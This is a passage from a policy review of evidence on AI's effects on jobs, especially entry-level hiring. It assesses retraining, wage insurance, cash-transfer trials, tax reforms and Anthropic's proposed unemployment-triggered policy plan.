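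The Danish comparison group also included AI users. Even where employers offered no encouragement, tools or training, 41 percent of workers had used a chatbot at work. A firm that stops hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work later would also count as a non-adopter. The hires it didn't make would show up in an occupation-wide decline, but not in a comparison of users with non-users.

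The evidence that AI reduced junior hiring is therefore strongest for coding. For other occupations, the evidence is mostly a correlation, and other causes account for an unknown part of the 19 percent shortfall. Both studies that compare employers also use data from before today's coding agents. The Danish records end in December 2024 and the Copilot data in June 2025, before Anthropic and Cursor sold versions of their coding tools for large companies. Only the payroll data cover the period since then, and they show that the gap kept widening.

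Evidence from elsewhere in Europe shows the same pattern. In France, Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, while total employment at heavy users of AI does not differ from that at other firms. In Germany, an early indicator in ifo Institut's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026) shows entry-level employment falling in highly exposed occupations while overall employment holds steady.

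In Germany, 29 percent of personnel managers are hiring no entry-level staff, but only 4 percent of those managers give AI and automation as the reason, according to ifo Institut's *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026).

### Amodei's forecast

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and drive unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, according to Humlum and Vestergaard.

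US unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and revisions removed another 78,000 from the previous two months. Unemployment fell only because the labor force shrank, by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. People who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed, so AI could have done some damage that the rate misses, but not on the scale Amodei described. The US labor force is roughly 170 million people, so counting the whole million as unemployed would raise the rate only to about 4.6 percent.

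The month's job losses were also not concentrated in the industries where AI is most capable. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and transportation and warehousing 13,000, while manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI. Some economists think the real constraint is a shortage of workers. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, quoted by Rainey, called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job already have one.

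Amodei's forecast most directly concerns young graduates. Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment Among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in their unemployment in summer 2026, compared with earlier summers or with older graduates. The result did not change when Wu included people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed. This is consistent with the payroll data if graduates who miss out on jobs exposed to AI find other work, perhaps at lower pay.

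Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so he could still be right. The closest available measure of entry-level white-collar work is young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI, which has fallen by 11 percent, compared with the 50 percent in his forecast. Unemployment has not started to rise toward 10 percent. But hiring can fall for years before the total number of jobs does, so low unemployment today is only weak evidence about 2030.

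### Pay and inequality

Pay has changed less than hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay growth between jobs more and less exposed to AI, at any age. Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Average pay can also hold steady while individual workers' pay falls, if firms hire fewer juniors and the remaining workforce is more senior. The researchers therefore looked at people who stayed with the same employer. Their pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small and not specific to young workers. Starting pay for young hires was not clearly linked to exposure.

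Rainey reports that US hourly wages rose by 3 percent in the year to November 2026 while prices rose by 3.7 percent, so workers as a whole could buy less with an hour's pay. Those figures don't link the loss to AI.

In experiments, beginners gained most from AI, which suggested that it would narrow the gap between them and experts. But even if that gap narrows among people who have jobs, the gap between them and people who can't get one can grow. If AI lets novices do 30 percent more per hour, a firm that needs the same amount of novice work as before needs 23 percent fewer novice hours. Experienced engineers are harder to replace, according to Raymond and Dillon, because their jobs combine coding with design and responsibility for other teams' work. Junior engineers more often write self-contained pieces of code, which a manager can give to an AI instead. If firms train too few juniors now,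 they may run short of experienced engineers later.

There is some evidence in the other direction. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to move into a new occupation, especially IT support. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may give newcomers access to expertise they lack. But people often change occupation for better pay, and newcomers may have more reason to use a chatbot, so the 12-point difference does not measure AI's effect on earnings.

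Women face more of the risk than men. In the United States they work in more exposed occupations at every age, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in ADP payroll data that employment fell more steeply for young women than for young men. The national difference may be smaller, because ADP's clients employ an unusually large share of women in exposed jobs. In occupations with few college graduates, the employment gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30, which suggests that a few years of experience protect these workers less.

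There is much less evidence on gaps between countries. Exposure scores are far lower in poor countries, but they do not measure what happens when a rich country's firms automate work they used to send abroad. India is an important case because it exports software services, and more than half of the firms in the Copilot study employed technical workers there. AI could help these workers by making distant colleagues' code easier to understand, or replace them if firms mainly send well-defined tasks abroad. Raymond and Dillon found no sign that Copilot shifted hiring toward India. After a contract review, technical hiring fell by about 6 percent there and 3 percent in firms' home countries, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that hiring fell more in India.

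## Which policies could limit the harm and spread the gains?

Leech and colleagues list three kinds of remedy: a universal basic income, incentives for companies to hire and for people to take jobs, and the use of AI to help policymakers. They think a basic income could make people better off overall, but they consider the uncertainty worryingly high. They add that hiring incentives might also preserve the dignity and social ties that come with work.

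Most trials of these and similar policies involved people who had lost work for reasons other than AI, or who had low incomes. AI's clearest effect so far is on young people whom employers did not hire, but several of the best-tested policies help only people who have already had a job.

### Retraining

The main US training program operates under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act and pays for courses such as nursing and data analysis. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) compared people in about 108,000 periods of training with similar people who received only job-search help. Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches. Those who trained for AI-intensive work gained about $1,040, 29 percent less than those who chose more general skills.

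In a revised version with data to 2024, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues estimate that training raised exposed workers' earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the gains mainly to people moving into less exposed jobs. The 2025 version included only people with earnings in all three quarters before and after the program, so it could measure training's effect on the pay of people who found work but not on their chances of finding it. Caseworkers also decided who got training, and they may have picked people who would have done well anyway.

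*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) is more pessimistic. Its analysis of over 23 million participation records from 2017 to 2023 found that the program rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation. Many returned to their old field, and some of the wage gains may only reflect recovery from an unusually bad period. But the two studies mostly cover different people. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues count only about 1.7 million spells of training from 2012 to 2023, so most of the 23 million records must belong to people who got lighter help, such as job-search advice.

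The best evidence for training comes from randomized trials of programs aimed at particular industries. These programs screen applicants, teach job skills and soft skills, and support people while they train. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reports that the programs raised low-wage workers' earnings by 12 to 34 percent, or $3,000 to $8,500 a year for someone who would otherwise earn $25,000. In WorkAdvance, one of the programs studied, the gains came from getting people into better-paying industries. According to J-PAL's *Sectoral Employment Programs as a Path to Quality Jobs*, the gains last in the trials that followed people for longer.

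Results still vary between providers. WorkAdvance enrolled 2,564 people with four providers between 2011 and 2013. *Long-Term Effects of a Sectorial Advancement Strategy* reports that in WorkAdvance's first three years, only some programs produced earnings gains, and only in some years. The programs also screen applicants, so the results may not apply to the people they turn away.

Training is less promising when the problem is a lack of junior jobs. If ten graduates compete for eight junior programming jobs, teaching all ten to code better still leaves two without one. Retraining could help those two move into an occupation that is hiring, and young people's employment in jobs less exposed to AI has grown. But a course does not replace the experience people gain in a first job. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues found that the gains from training came mostly in years when employers were short of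 workers, so training could become less valuable just as more people need it.

The people in the sample were not typical young graduates either. Harvard Gazette (2025) lists customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks among the most common exposed occupations in the sample. Less than 1 percent of trainees were in the track for people aged 14 to 24, although young adults could also join other tracks.

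Governments may not need to retrain most of the workers exposed to AI. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* counts 34.7 million US workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, of whom 23.9 million are better placed than average to change jobs. Another 3.3 million are highly exposed and poorly placed to change jobs, and this smaller group would be easier to target.

### Wage insurance and hiring subsidies

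People who lose a job often have to accept lower pay to get another. Wage insurance temporarily makes up part of the difference. Under a US program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, people aged 50 or over could get up to half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone who went from $45,000 a year to $35,000 could receive up to $5,000 a year.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared workers who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with those who lost them just before. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, so they measured the difference between the same two age groups among workers whose trade-aid applications the government had rejected, and subtracted it.

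Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years, though the difference disappeared after four years. Workers just too young to qualify earned about $68,600 on average over the four years, and eligible workers earned at least $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy. They earned more because they went back to work about three months sooner. The subsidy did not lead them to accept lower wages, but it did not move them into growing industries.

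The program also paid for itself, because the taxes on the extra earnings and the savings on unemployment benefits exceeded the payments. Hyman, Kovak and Leive warn that this could change if the program covered far more workers. If jobs are scarce, a person who returns to work sooner may take a job that someone else would have got.

Trials abroad were less successful. Canada offered to cover 75 percent of the gap between a worker's old and new wages but required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. In the US program, more than 40 percent of eligible workers who found a job took longer than that. Germany required people to apply before starting the new job, and few did. These rules may explain the weak results, though both studies were too imprecise to rule out a useful effect.

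A hiring subsidy pays the employer rather than the worker. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that wage insurance had larger and faster effects than the average reported in earlier research on employer subsidies, though nobody has compared the two directly on the same workers. Employers also collect hiring subsidies for people they would have hired anyway. If a subsidy costs $5,000 per hire and only one hire in five happens because of it, each extra job costs $25,000.

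For young people shut out of jobs exposed to AI, a hiring subsidy may work better than wage insurance. Wage insurance is based on a previous wage, and a graduate who has never had a job doesn't have one. A subsidy for a first job could offset what an employer would save by giving the work to AI, at least while those savings are small.

### Cash payments

A universal basic income would pay everyone a regular sum without conditions. The best US evidence on large payments comes from a trial by the nonprofit OpenResearch. The trial, reported by Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, followed 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. A random 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month for three years, and the rest received $50 a month. The larger payment raised household income by about 40 percent. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, provided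 $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto Department of Economics.

The payments reduced work moderately. In the January 2026 revision, Vivalt and colleagues report that recipients' labor market participation fell by 4.1 percentage points and that they worked one to two hours less per week. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar transferred, the household's other income fell by 28 cents. Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure. They stayed out of work slightly longer between jobs but did not find better ones.

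Well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the control group's level. That is disappointing, but the money still let people buy more and work less, which they evidently valued. A fall in work would also matter less if AI left too few jobs, since people who choose shorter hours leave more work for others. Keynes imagined sharing the available work in a similar way.

The trial shows how extra money affects people when the rest of the economy stays the same. Payments to everyone, unlike payments to 1,000 people, could noticeably change wages and rents, because employers might have to offer more to attract staff for unpleasant jobs and landlords might charge more. The recipients also did not pay for the program. Giving $1,000 a month to about 270 million US adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of GDP, and the taxes needed to fund it could reduce work further.

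People might respond more strongly to a permanent income than to a temporary one because they could safely give up a job or plan a different career. But standard theory predicts that people will save most of a payment they know will end. Under that theory, recipients would have spent only about $95 a month more than the control group. They spent far more, so the temporary payments may be a better guide to the effects of permanent ones than the theory implies.

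The trial is probably least informative about widespread job loss from AI, the scenario that motivates interest in a basic income. It took place while pay for low-wage workers was rising fast, and it included few middle-aged professionals who might lose well-paid careers. Higher-income participants cut back their work more than lower-income ones.

### Taxes and public ownership

If AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, finding people jobs won't be enough to spread the gains. Workers' share of US income was fairly stable for decades after the Second World War and has drifted down since about 2000. Most of that fall came before generative AI, but further automation could lower the share further.

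A lower labor share also reduces tax revenue, because the US taxes wages more heavily than capital. According to Sara Brown of MIT Sloan, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo put the average rate at about 25 percent for labor and, in the 2000s and 2010s, 5 percent for capital. With those rates and a national income of 100, revenue changes as follows:

| Labor share | Tax from labor | Tax from capital | Total |
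|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 40% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 20% | 5 | 4 | 9 |

If the labor share fell from 60 to 40 percent, national income would have to grow by 31 percent just to keep revenue at 17. More generally, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) prove in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that as capital's share approaches 100 percent, the most a government can raise by taxing wages approaches zero as a share of output.

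Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the difference in tax rates also encourages wasteful automation. Suppose a task costs $100 if a person does it and $110 if a machine does. A 25 percent tax on the wages and a 5 percent tax on the machine raise the costs to $125 and $115.50. The firm then chooses the machine, even though the machine uses more resources.

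The Brookings paper *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* estimates that replacing the tax system of the 2010s with the best mix of taxes would raise employment by 4 percent and the labor share by 0.78 percentage points. If that is not feasible, smaller reforms would raise employment by 1.1 to 2 percent, and an extra tax on automation would then help. A simpler reform, according to the paper, is to reduce bonus depreciation, which lets firms write off much of the cost of equipment immediately.

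Critics of higher taxes on capital usually argue that they discourage investment and make the economy less productive. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that capital and labor are about equally sensitive to taxes, according to BloombergQuint. They also think that some machines, such as self-checkouts, displace people without raising productivity much. The Tax Foundation objects that they ignore the useful work that displaced workers can do elsewhere. ITIF (2020), a technology think tank, argues that higher taxes on machinery would significantly slow wage growth.

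Taxing a machine that is barely better than a worker costs the economy little, but taxing one that doubles output costs it a lot. A tax office would struggle to tell the two apart. Taxing labor and capital at the same general rates avoids that problem.

Korinek and Lockwood ask how to raise money with the least damage, leaving aside taxes meant to steer technology. They favor taxing consumption if AI displaces most labor. A consumption tax reaches people who live off wealth as well as those who live off wages, and it doesn't discourage saving if the rate stays constant. It takes a larger share of income from poor people, who spend most of what they receive, but the government can offset this by dividing the revenue equally. With a 20 percent tax, someone who spends $20,000 pays $4,000 and someone who spends $200,000 pays $40,000. If each gets back $22,000, the poorer person gains $18,000.

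On this view, a tax on consumers' use of chatbots is acceptable, but a tax on the robots or computing power that businesses use is premature because it would discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood would tax this capital directly only if AI systems came to hold and reinvest most wealth, so that little of it reached human consumers. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate on the capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. If the capital earned 10 percent a year, the tax would give people 4 percent and the stock would grow by 6 percent. According to the Brookings page for *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

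Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents heavily at any stage. Rents are profits beyond what investors needed to make an investment worthwhile, such as those from a monopoly or a unique dataset. In practice, they are hard to distinguish from a fair reward for a risky bet that succeeded.

Public ownership, through a sovereign wealth fund or an investment account for each citizen, would capture a share of AI profits without discouraging new investment. It would also act as insurance, since it would pay most if AI companies became very profitable. But the government would have to buy the shares or persuade companies to give them up, and share prices may already reflect the expected profits. A small account would also fall far short of replacing a wage. At 7 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 after 18 years.

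### What the US has enacted and proposed

Most US policies on AI and jobs are still proposals. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills explicitly about this subject between March 2025 and March 2026. On August 3, the law firm Steptoe's (2026) selective tracker of federal AI legislation listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

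| Measure | US status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Federally funded job training | In force |
| Unemployment insurance, up to 26 weeks in most states | In force |
| Investment accounts that the government seeds at birth | In force |
| Wage insurance for older workers who lose jobs to trade | Enacted, but closed to new applicants in 2022 |
| Tax credit for employers that provide AI training | Proposed in February |
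| National Workforce Transition Fund | Proposed in July |
| Layoff notices that disclose the role of AI | Under consideration in several states |

*Tech bills of the week* (Nextgov, 2026) describes the training credit and a bill to fund training for workers at risk from AI. *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* (MultiState) describes state proposals on layoff notices.

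Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would help young people more directly than most existing programs. The bill would create a national board to support training. According to PolicyRisk's summary (2026), it would pay for training accounts and for programs that help employers keep and redeploy staff, with priority for recent graduates as well as people who have lost jobs or pay. Temporary tax changes for AI data centers would help cover the cost.

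Experts warn that existing unemployment insurance is unlikely to cover many of the workers most at risk (Casselman, 2026, *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses*). A graduate looking for a first job, for example, usually has no earnings record to support a claim.

### Anthropic's unemployment trigger

In June 2026 Anthropic published a plan for how the US government should respond as job losses get worse. Anthropic (2026) uses the unemployment rate as the "primary trigger":

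| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for more people, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, relief for people who have run out of benefits or cannot find a first job, rules on the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support and new taxes, with basic income and sovereign wealth funds among the options |

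Anthropic has a financial interest in these choices. It sells the technology and was moving toward a public share offering when it published the plan, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Anthropic promises to pay its "fair share" but does not yet advocate any particular tax on AI companies. *Policy on the AI Exponential* pledges $350 million for research and fellowships. Anthropic also wants to let the investment accounts, which can now hold only index funds, hold stakes in AI companies. That could increase demand for shares like its own. Its support for rules on how fast AI displaces workers runs against its commercial interest, although the rules would take effect only if unemployment reached about 10 percent.

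The trigger would probably miss a fall in junior hiring. The payroll data imply a shortfall of about 12 exposed jobs for every 100 workers aged 22 to 25. The US has roughly 12 million workers of that age, so the same shortfall nationwide would be about 1.4 million jobs. Even if every missing job left one more person unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.8 percentage points, from 4.2 percent in June (Fortune, 2026) to 5.0 percent. That would barely reach the first tier, but the relief for people who can't find a first job is in the second. The real effect on unemployment is smaller because many young people take other jobs, stay in education or stop looking.

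Anthropic recognizes that the unemployment rate can miss harm and recommends also watching labor force participation, underemployment, wages and the labor share. But it sets no thresholds for them and doesn't propose a separate measure for young workers. In Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, unemployment stays within its historical range even in scenarios where AI doubles economic growth, so the top tier might never apply in those scenarios. According to Fortune, Anthropic economist Peter McCrory wrote in July 2026 that AI had not yet significantly affected the US labor market, although the company's plan cites weaker entry-level employment.

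A trigger that compares hiring of people in their early twenties in jobs exposed to AI with their hiring in other jobs would respond sooner. It would also give more false alarms, since interest rates and the end of a hiring boom can produce the same pattern. False alarms are tolerable for cheap measures such as a temporary subsidy for first jobs, but they would make the trigger a weak basis for a permanent new tax.

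### AI as a policy tool

Governments could also use AI to run or design these policies, but the early examples are discouraging. Leech and colleagues report that Poland's labor ministry automated the sorting of unemployed people into categories such as job placement, vocational training and apprenticeships, then dismantled the system after widespread reports of inaccuracy. AI that recommends vacancies to jobseekers has done better, with modest effects on re-employment in several countries, according to Anthropic. The "AI Economist" used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to set taxes in a simulated economy. No government had used it for real policy when Leech and colleagues wrote, though they thought that successors could help check proposals. The results of such a simulation depend on its assumptions about how people behave, and those assumptions can be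 wrong. People in the cash trial, for example, saved far less than standard theory predicts.
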